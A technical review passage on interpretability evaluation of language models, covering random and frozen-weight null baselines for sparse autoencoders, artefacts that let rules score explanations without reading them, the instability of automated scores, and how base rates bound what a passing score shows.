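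Probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Korznikov and colleagues select the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a classifier on it. The SAE with a frozen decoder achieves 87% of the fully trained SAE's margin over chance (0.5), and the one with a frozen encoder achieves 62%. The researchers suggest the nulls do this well because a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents will contain some that correlate with any concept. When the classifier could use five latents, the fully trained SAE scored 0.849 and the best null 0.797, so the null made about a third more errors.

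Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact without affecting others. For example, the researchers replace some of the latent activations on "Paris" with those on "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which latents to replace. The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

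An edit that does nothing would therefore score about 0.5, because it never changes the target and always preserves the rest. In layer 12, the frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 is only a quarter of the fully trained SAE's. In the other two layers, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama failed to train, with an explained variance of 0.000 and chance-level probing, and still scored 0.485 on editing. Since editing hardly worked with any SAE in those two layers, the close scores there provide little evidence about the nulls.

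Each frozen null had two versions, one with random directions drawn uniformly and one with directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations. With the soft-frozen decoder, that makes five nulls. Two SAE designs and three layers bring the total to 30 comparisons per test. The next table shows how often the fully trained SAE was significantly better.

| Null | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
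|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-frozen decoder | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Frozen decoder | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Frozen encoder | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs therefore roughly holds for the soft-frozen decoder on interpretability and editing, but mostly fails for the two frozen baselines on editing and probing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the tests could have missed moderate differences. The main results used the best-performing form of each baseline, which slightly favours the baselines.

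### How much a cosine of 0.8 leaves free

The soft-frozen decoder did best on editing, but it is also the least random of the three. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction is 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction. The perpendicular part can be learned in training, and it makes up 36% of the vector's squared length (0.6² = 0.36).

This is a lot of freedom in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A random direction's cosine similarity to a concept has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. But a soft-frozen latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 even if it starts at right angles to the concept.

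Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting close enough to a given concept to end up pointing exactly at it is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE can't represent arbitrary concepts and must be combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation rules out an exact match, but several latents that each have a large component along a concept can still represent it together. Suppose 16 latents are active together, each with a component of 0.6 along the same concept and a random component of 0.8. The concept components add up to 9.6. The random components point in different directions and add up to only about √16 × 0.8 = 3.2, so the sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the concept.

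The researchers also tried tighter limits for BatchTopK in layer 12. The last row below is for the frozen decoder with uniformly drawn directions, the same kind of random start the soft-frozen SAEs had.

| Minimum cosine to the start | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
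| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues note that probing and editing scores hardly change between 0.80 and 0.95, and take this as evidence that these tests don't measure how well an SAE has learned its directions. But explained variance and editing scores drop most at the last step, when the remaining 10% is removed. Even that 10% allows a cosine similarity of 0.31 to a chosen concept, about 15 standard deviations above chance, so a small amount of learning seems to matter a great deal for editing. Probing scores don't show this drop, so they depend much less on the decoder.

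A later experiment also casts doubt on whether lazy training describes finished SAEs. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained smaller SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with and without the requirement that each decoder vector keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. The median similarity was 0.231 without this limit and 0.800 with it, so a typical vector in the limited SAEs moved as far as it could. These SAEs were trained on only 12 million tokens, fewer than Korznikov and colleagues used when they found that decoder vectors barely moved. Differences in learning rate or SAE design might explain the discrepancy.

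### Firing patterns learned and fixed by chance

A frozen decoder has fully random directions, but the interpretability test doesn't use them. The explainer and scorer are given only information about which passages activate a latent, and the encoder determines that. The encoder is trained in both decoder nulls, so their high interpretability scores show that a latent can have an easily described firing pattern even if its decoder direction is mostly random. The scores don't show that random firing patterns are easy to describe.

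The frozen encoder tests random firing patterns. Each of its latents measures the projection onto a random direction and is active when the projection exceeds a learned threshold, so the latent is close to a random direction with its weaker activations removed. With 160 of 73,728 latents active on a token, an average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens.

About 30% of these latents scored above 0.7 with BatchTopK. Lucky guessing can't explain this, because a scorer that guessed on all 100 passages would get more than 70 right less than once in 10,000 attempts. The clustering described for BERT might explain it, since the top 0.2% of tokens along a random direction would often come from a few clusters.

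The 30% is a base rate for this test at a pass mark of 0.7. At least two thirds of fully trained latents must pass, because with fewer, their mean score would be below 0.90 even if every passing latent scored the maximum of 1. Fully trained latents are therefore more than twice as likely to pass as latents with random firing patterns. Comparing 0.87 with 0.90 makes the difference look much smaller.

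Individual examples can still mislead. Among the best-scoring latents of the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, Korznikov and colleagues found some that responded to words expressing kindness, to future events and deadlines, and to names of sports teams. A reader who saw only these latents would probably assume they came from an SAE trained in the usual way.

### A test with known concepts

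Nobody knows the true list of concepts in Gemma, so the researchers also created artificial activations from a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the concepts and built each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, matching the data. A concept counted as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

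When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 concepts. In a second version, a few concepts were common and most were rare, as seems true of real models. Three of the four SAE designs then explained about 71% of the variance and recovered 7–9% of the concepts, almost all of them common. BatchTopK recovered 297 and JumpReLU 225. The fourth design, TopK, recovered more.

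An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the concepts that produced them. How far this applies to real SAEs is less certain, because the artificial data pack 3,200 concepts into 100 dimensions. Suppose 20 concepts are active with strength 1, and an encoder already has all the true directions. The cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the active concepts give each inactive one a score that averages 0, with a standard deviation of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45. An active concept scores 1 on average, with a similar spread. With 3,180 inactive concepts, the 20 highest scores would include only about 7 of the active ones.

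The same calculation for 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 concepts, with 160 active at a time, gives about 115 correct out of 160. If Gemma's concepts were random directions, they would be much easier to tell apart than the artificial ones. The artificial data are harder in this respect, although the researchers argue that SAEs that fail on simple data are unlikely to do better on realistic data. But crowding can't fully explain the poor results, because TopK did better on the same data.

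The researchers also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a separate artificial dataset with correlated concepts. TopK again found the true directions best. With 100 latents active, the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.825 for TopK and 0.375 to 0.499 for the others. All four designs, however, explained at least 84% of the variance. TopK had no such advantage on Gemma, where its restricted versions stayed about as close to the fully trained SAE as those of the other designs.

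### Later wording and later experiments

The conclusion of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has become more cautious since the paper first appeared. In February 2026, its abstract concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", and a summary posted with it called them "barely better than random baselines". The abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, concludes instead that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues also write that their work is not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm. They recommend training all three nulls alongside any new SAE design, using several random seeds, and examining the gap on each test separately.

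Papers that cite the result often drop these distinctions. Noël writes that frozen random baselines match fully trained SAEs on reconstruction as well as on the other tests, although the fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) refers to "random-feature baselines" without separating the nulls. Chanin checks SAE benchmarks in a different way, by examining whether scores stay stable when researchers retrain an SAE with a new seed, agree with known concepts in artificial data, and distinguish more trained SAEs from less trained ones. Huang and colleagues' work on paraphrases and *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) cite the nulls as a reason for more specific tests of what SAEs learn.

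Noël also compared fully trained, soft-frozen and untrained SAEs by removing one latent's contribution from the residual stream, measuring how much Gemma's next-token predictions changed, and dividing by the size of that contribution. Latents from the fully trained SAE had 2.10 times the effect of latents from the untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect of soft-frozen latents. Noël attributes most of the advantage over the untrained SAE to the encoder. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the soft-frozen decoder had also learned part of its directions. A fully frozen decoder would better separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's.

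The result also depended on the limit. In a more closely matched comparison, the ratio was 1.11 with a limit of 0.8 (not significantly different from 1) and 1.36 with a limit of 0.9. Noël describes the soft-frozen SAE as close to the smallest change that still produces a genuinely different SAE, and doesn't treat it as a random baseline.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a causal test of fully frozen decoders that Makelov and colleagues ran before Korznikov and colleagues' study. A model had to name the right one of two people in a sentence, and Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents at a time to change its answer. SAEs with frozen random decoders did markedly worse than fully trained ones, which agrees with the frozen decoder's low editing score in Gemma. Limiting an edit to a few latents probably makes the test harder for random directions, because it may take many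 of them to add up to the direction of one concept.

Other experiments used random encoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested SAEs on matching corresponding items, such as entries in formal mathematics or biomedical terms. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity made matching significantly worse in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The random encoder also did worse than the original activation vectors, so sparsity alone gave no benefit on this task. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares SAE latents with a random dictionary of equal sparsity for predicting properties of clinical trials. To predict a trial's sample size, a method that keeps only useful inputs selected 107 SAE latents and 408 random directions, but the random dictionary had about 25 times as many candidates, which could explain some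 of the difference.

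## Scores earned without reading the explanation, and scores that change with the pipeline

An automated score should depend on how well a description fits a unit, but it can also depend on how the researchers built the test. The layout of the test passages may reveal the answers, some scoring methods barely penalise a wrong description, and the same latent may score well with one set of passages and badly with another.

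### A rule that only checks the middle token

Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 randomly chosen SAE latents from GPT-2 small. The scorers were almost always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Chen compared these scorers with a rule that ignores the description and the words, and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and the language models averaged 0.838.

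The rule works because of how the software prepares the passages:

1. For a passage that activates the latent, it cuts out 17 tokens around the highest activation. The peak is therefore the ninth token, right in the middle, in 91.3% of these passages.
2. It marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which nearly always includes the ninth.
3. For a passage that doesn't activate the latent, it marks tokens at random positions, but restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time. The marks therefore fall in the same places in all of a latent's non-activating passages, and almost never on the ninth token.

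The number of marks also indicates whether a passage is activating. Activating passages average 1.9 marks and non-activating ones 3.6, and a rule that only counts marks scores 0.969.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the originals. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in non-activating passages. If those positions were fully random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and would no longer beat the language models on significantly more than half of the tests. This drop is plausible because 3.6 random marks among 17 tokens would cover the middle one in about a fifth of non-activating passages. The counting rule doesn't use positions, so a wrong guess wouldn't change its score.

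Chen found no sign that the language models used the middle-token cue. In a separate set of 50 latents from the same SAE, three scorers each saw 11 activating passages without a mark in the middle and accepted 9 or 10 of them. They also rejected all five non-activating passages with a mark there. These samples are too small to settle the question. The scorers did better on latents where counting marks works well, either because they used the count or because latents with one sharp peak are easier to judge. The language models may have reached 0.838 by using the descriptions, but a rule that ignores the descriptions can score higher, so the score is weak evidence that the descriptions are right.

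Rules that ignore the explanation can still score well when the crop changes. Newer Neuronpedia tests for Gemma use 127-token passages in which the peak can be anywhere, and the middle-token rule scores only 0.552 on them. Counting marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this result covers only 12 latents. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, always marks the same position in non-activating passages, so a rule that rejects any passage with a mark there scores 0.978.

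Chen proves that no rule based on marks alone can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the mark patterns of activating and non-activating passages. D is 0 if the patterns have the same distribution in both kinds of passage and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. Copying the mark patterns of activating passages onto non-activating ones would reduce the balanced accuracy of every such rule to 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but didn't test it. Detection avoids the problem because its passages have no marks.

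### Splitting a simulation score in two

Cunningham and colleagues noticed a different weakness of simulation scores in their work on Pythia. On a top-and-random set, a scorer can do well just by telling the top passages from the random ones. Chen measured how much this could contribute to the score on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top passages first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for all others scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it didn't see the order. But the result shows that, on these neurons, knowing which passages are the top ones is enough to score higher than GPT-4 did using the descriptions.

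A formula separates the two skills. If r is the correlation over all tokens of all passages, then

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

- r_w is the correlation within passages, computed after subtracting each passage's average from its true and predicted activations.
- r_b is the correlation between the passages' true averages and their predicted averages, weighted by passage length.
- η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

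The formula holds because each activation is its passage's average plus a deviation from that average. The deviations add up to zero in each passage, so they are uncorrelated with the averages, and the covariance is the sum of a part within passages and a part between them.

In a made-up example, two four-token passages have average activations of 3 and 1. A quarter of the variance in activation lies between the passages, so η = 0.5.

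| | Passage A | Passage B | Part within passages | Part between passages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activations | 2, 6, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | | | |
| Predictions from the topic alone | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right token in A, wrong token in B | 2, 6, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Right tokens, but equal averages | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |

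The first two sets of predictions get the same score, although only one of them contains any information about tokens.

Predictions that are constant within each passage can score at most η. Across the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, so a scorer given only each passage's average activation would easily beat GPT-4. Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that chooses from fixed answers instead of writing text, on the same neurons and descriptions. It scored 0.197, but 0.027 of its 0.037 lead over GPT-4 came from predicting differences between passages and only 0.010 from picking out the right tokens within them.

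### Shuffled explanations on natural text

To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text for 49 of the GPT-2 latents. Each latent had five passages in which its activity peaked at a random position and five random passages. Predicting activity at one fixed position for all latents now scored at most 0.015.

Each scorer then took the test twice, once with the true descriptions and once with descriptions Chen had shuffled among the latents. A scorer that relies on layout, or on which words tend to activate latents in general, should do equally well both times. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the true descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it did use the descriptions. Its score was not clearly better than the 0.171 obtained by predicting activity at the best position for each latent, but finding that position requires knowing the true activations.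 Jev scored 0.331 with true descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Differences within passages accounted for 0.285 of the 0.331.

Both models scored higher on Neuronpedia's stored passages than on natural text, but lower than a rule that always predicts activity on the middle token. Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the natural ones. The middle-token cue may not explain the whole drop, because the natural passages were also longer and included more random text. The ranking of the latents changed less. Jev's scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a preregistered test didn't show that the cue affects which latents look best.

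Training a scorer on cued passages is riskier. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict active tokens. It scored 0.526 on new latents, and 0.438 when trained without any descriptions.

Shuffling descriptions measures a test's chance level but not its base rate, so a random direction whose top passages share a theme could still pass this control.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

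A scorer who reads a wrong description carefully can still give it a good score if the scoring formula doesn't penalise the error. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets. It is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. All three active pictures fit the description "animal", so a test that uses only active pictures gives "animal" the same score as "pet". A test that uses only pictures fitting the description has the opposite bias, and gives "dog" the same score as "pet". Intersection over union distinguishes all three descriptions, giving "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

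The researchers turned this into two tests of 18 scoring methods. They used vision and language models whose units they could match to labelled concepts, and degraded the labels. In one test they removed half of a concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the other they doubled the labels by adding random inputs, which imitates one that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. The table gives the share of units for which it did.

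| Way of scoring | Score fell after removing half the labels | Score fell after doubling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top-activating inputs that fit | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Correlation, top-and-random set | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, evenly drawn inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

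Rare concepts cause most of the failures. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of inputs and the description fits those inputs plus another 1%. The unit is inactive on half of the inputs the description fits, so the intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. But the description still correctly excludes 99% of the inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy falls only to 0.995. The description "the years 2000 and 2001" kept its perfect score for the "2000" neuron in much the same way.

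Most automated scores for language models come from simulation on top-and-random sets, detection and fuzzing. Researchers usually report these scores using one of the measures that failed the second test, so the scores tend to favour descriptions that are too broad. This bias matters for random directions because their top passages may share a topic that also occurs in many passages where the direction is barely active.

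Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly identical results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories. They also checked how well each score picks out the correct description of units with known concepts. Correlation did best on evenly drawn inputs and much worse on top-and-random sets. They recommend correlation, F1, intersection over union and two similar measures, but regard passing their tests as a minimum requirement. Evenly drawn inputs also require the scorer to judge far more text.

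### Four measures for one description

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, proposed measuring several kinds of fit separately:

- Clarity is high if text that a language model writes to match the description activates the unit more than random text does.
- Responsiveness is high if natural passages that express the concept activate the unit more than passages that don't.
- Purity is high if only passages that express the concept activate the unit strongly.
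- Faithfulness is high if changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

A description can score well on some measures and badly on others. One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". That description scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because ordinary sentences about belts don't activate the unit.

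The group then looked at published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% of sampled neurons with the highest simulation scores scored only slightly higher than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and lower on purity. Selecting neurons by simulation score therefore didn't select ones that respond to only one concept.

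The comparison between neurons and SAE latents also depends on the measure. These are the averages for 1,000 of each in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Neurons score higher than latents on clarity, apparently because many latents respond to something so specific that text generated from a slightly inexact description doesn't activate them. Puri and colleagues changed the activations of neurons and latents in different ways, so the faithfulness scores are hard to compare. They didn't test random directions.

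A score also depends heavily on the explainer. The latents' descriptions had an average purity of 0.35 when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote them and 0.73 when GPT-4o did. Giving the explainer 50 passages instead of 5 raised purity from 0.67 to 0.71. The units were the same each time, so scores from different studies can't be compared unless the studies used similar explainers.

### Repeating the test with other passages

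Van der Ben and colleagues studied how far such choices change the scores of individual latents. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with up to about 270 latents in each experiment. They scored each latent by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity while varying one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus (a mixed collection called the Pile, web text, Wikipedia or computer code)
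- the random draw, with five sets of ten passages from a latent's 100 top-activating ones
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description, with three paraphrases

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

Suppose three latents score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in one draw. If they get the same scores in every other draw, all the variance lies between latents and the ICC is 1. If the same three scores are shuffled at random among the latents in each draw, the ICC is around 0, and a latent's score in one draw doesn't help predict its score in another. The average score is 0.5 in both cases. ICC estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. The researchers count an ICC under 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

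| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Low agreement between corpora needn't be an error, since a latent can behave differently in code and in ordinary prose, much as BERT's neurons seemed to change meaning between corpora. This doesn't explain low agreement between different draws from the same corpus. In one case, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, so comparing the descriptions would not have revealed that the latent's simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

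This instability doesn't show in the average detection scores, which stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws in Pythia because errors in individual scores largely cancel out over more than 200 latents. Small errors are still enough to reorder the latents, because their detection scores differ little (a standard deviation of about 0.05). When the researchers compared the ten best latents from different draws, the lists for simulation overlapped about as much as randomly chosen lists would. Someone who picks the "most interpretable" latents from a single draw may therefore get a quite different set from the next one. With paraphrases, the lists for detection shared about nine of their ten latents.

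The simulation averages are not stable, however, and they move in a suspicious way.

| Draw | Mean simulation score, Pythia | Mean simulation score, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

If each latent's passages were an independent random sample, the averages would vary by only a few hundredths and wouldn't rise and fall together in two unrelated models. The draws probably had something in common, such as a random seed that picked the same ranks from every latent's top 100. The shifts in the averages lower the ICC, but removing them would raise it only to roughly 0.1 in Pythia and less in Apertus. The published simulation prompt also specifies one number per passage, whereas the usual test uses one per token, so the usual test could be more stable than these figures suggest.

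The fuzzing results may not carry over to other studies either. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above the chance level of 0.5, so the test can't rank latents consistently in this setup. Paulo and colleagues had measured a median accuracy of 0.76 for latents in Gemma.

Even so, these choices have a large effect compared with the differences researchers usually want to measure. With everything else fixed, three SAE designs for Pythia had mean simulation scores between 0.60 and 0.76, while the five draws moved the mean for a single design by 0.65. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation over several draws and reporting the ICC or the overlap between top lists along with the averages. Researchers comparing trained latents with random directions also need to use the same corpus, sampling method, explainer and scorer for both, because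 a difference in any of these could produce or hide a gap.

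## What a high score shows once the base rate is known

The experiments described so far used different units, nulls, raters and tests. The table lists the main experiments, with the result for the units under study next to the result for the null.

| Study | Units | Null | Rater | Test | Result for units | Result for null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Neurons in image classifiers | Random directions | The researchers | Shared theme in top images | Themes, no count | Themes, no count |
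| Bau and colleagues | Neurons in AlexNet | The same layer, rotated | Software with labelled images | Number of distinct concepts matched | Full number | 80% fewer |
| Colin and colleagues | Units in ResNet-50 | The same units, with middle-ranked images | People | Choice between two images | 83% | 60% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Coordinates of BERT's last layer | Random directions | Two annotators | Pattern in ten top sentences | 80% | 82% |
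| Bills and colleagues | MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL | Random directions | GPT-4 | Mean simulation score | 0.147 | About 0.06 |
| Bricken and colleagues | SAE latents in a one-layer model | Latents of the model with shuffled weights | Claude | Predicting which tokens a latent promotes | 74% | 50% |
| Paulo and colleagues | SAE latents in Gemma | SAE with random weights | A Llama model | Median fuzzing accuracy | 0.76 | 0.55 |
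| Heap and colleagues | SAE latents in Pythia-6.9B | Latents of untrained versions | A Llama model | Mean fuzzing AUROC, 16 latents per version | About 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | SAE latents in Gemma | Soft-frozen decoder | GPT-4o-mini | Mean detection accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | The same latents | Frozen encoder | GPT-4o-mini | Share scoring above 0.7 | At least 67% | About 30% |
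| Chen | Descriptions of GPT-2 latents | Shuffled descriptions | Jev | Mean simulation score | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* | K-means clusters in Qwen | None | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Telling a cluster from a mixed set | 97% | Not measured |

### Which results can be compared

The two results in each row come from the same study and test, so comparing them is usually fair. Comparing results from different rows is much harder, because they include counts, pass rates, correlations and accuracies with different chance levels. For example, a score of 0.3 is good for simulation but worse than guessing for fuzzing.

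Researchers can't reliably convert one kind of score into another either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the combined accuracy of detection and fuzzing. Each score therefore accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the other.

Even two rows with the same test may not be comparable. The rows for Gemma and Pythia-6.9B both use fuzzing, but they cover different models and SAEs, and one reports median accuracy while the other reports mean AUROC. Scores also depend heavily on which passages are used. In Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues attributed 59% of the variance in simulation scores to the random draw of passages and less than 7% to SAE design.

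Whether a score beats its null is easier to compare across studies than by how much, provided the nulls are of the same kind. Neurons scored higher than random directions in AlexNet and GPT-2 XL but only tied with them in BERT's residual stream, as expected if a nonlinearity sets individual coordinates apart from other directions. But the three studies also used different tests.

### Choosing the null

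Each null helps to answer a different question.

| Null | Question |
|---|---|
| Random directions in the same layer | Are these particular axes special? |
| An untrained or scrambled network | Did training create the feature? |
| An SAE with frozen weights | Did it matter that the SAE learned its dictionary? |
| Shuffled descriptions | Does the score depend on the description? |

For example, suppose a latent in a trained Pythia model responds only to the word "vegetables". Its description will score far higher than one borrowed from another latent, which is strong evidence that the description is right. The latent will probably also score higher than most random directions, which respond to a mixture of words, and this is some evidence that its direction is special. But the score is no evidence that training created the direction, because an SAE trained on an untrained Pythia can contain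 an equally good "vegetables" latent.

Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained on a layer's activations. One probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The trained token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. When the paper kept these embeddings and randomised all the later layers, the last layer's activations still explained 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but most of the probe's success came from the embeddings. A null that also randomised the embeddings would probably have made the later layers look responsible for all of it.

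The paper also gives a simple significance test. Researchers run the whole analysis on the real network and on B randomised ones, then compute

p = (1 + number of null results at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1)

A test that compares a probe on the trained network with probes on 20 randomised networks can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. The researchers applied the test to probes that judged from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after randomly initialised layers process them.

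A significance test shows whether a difference is likely to be real, but a real difference can be too small to help much in judging any single unit. Researchers need the pass rates themselves for that.

### From pass rates to probabilities

Call a unit meaningful if it has the property that the null lacks. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a unit is meaningful after it passes a test:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | meaningful) / P(pass | null)

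The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The table gives the probability that a passing unit is meaningful at different null pass rates, assuming that meaningful units pass 90% of the time. It covers units that had a 50% or a 10% chance of being meaningful before the test.

| Null units that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability after passing, from 50% | Probability after passing, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
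| 5% | 18 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 85% | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

When the null pass rate is 85%, a pass provides almost no evidence. A failure provides slightly more, since it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.40.

Researchers rarely know how often meaningful units pass, but the base rate is enough to calculate the highest possible likelihood ratio. Meaningful units can't pass more than 100% of the time, so the ratio is at most 1 divided by the base rate. In the BERT experiment, 82% of random directions passed, so the ratio is at most 1.22, and a pass could raise the probability that a unit is meaningful from 0.50 to at most 0.55. For the frozen encoder in Gemma, the base rate was about 30%, so the ratio is at most about 3.3 and the probability could rise from 0.50 to at most 0.77.

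The ratio can also fall below 1. In Bricken and colleagues' simulation test, latents of the shuffled model had the higher median score, so a high score could be slight evidence that a latent came from that model.

### Estimating the meaningful share of a dictionary

The same quantities give an estimate of how many units in a dictionary are meaningful. Let π be the meaningful share, t the pass rate of meaningful units and b the base rate. The observed pass rate q mixes the two groups:

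q = πt + (1 − π)b, so π = (q − b) / (t − b)

The next table applies this to two made-up studies that each rated 200 units. In both, t is 90% and the estimated share is 70%, but the base rates differ.

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Units that pass | 144 of 200 (72%) | 177 of 200 (88.5%) |
| Estimated meaningful share | 0.42 / 0.60 = 70% | 0.035 / 0.05 = 70% |
| Standard error of the pass rate | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
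| Standard error of the share | 5.3 points | 45 points |
| 95% interval for the share | 60% to 80% | 0% to 100% |

Dividing by t − b magnifies the sampling error. At a base rate of 85% it magnifies the error twentyfold, so the study provides no information about the share of meaningful units, even though 88.5% of its units passed. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either side would take about 15,600 rated units. Even then, a small error in t would matter. If meaningful units pass 92% of the time instead of 90%, the estimate drops from 70% to 50%.

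These intervals treat the base rate and t as known exactly. If the first study had estimated each from 200 units of its own, its interval would widen slightly, to between 58% and 82%.

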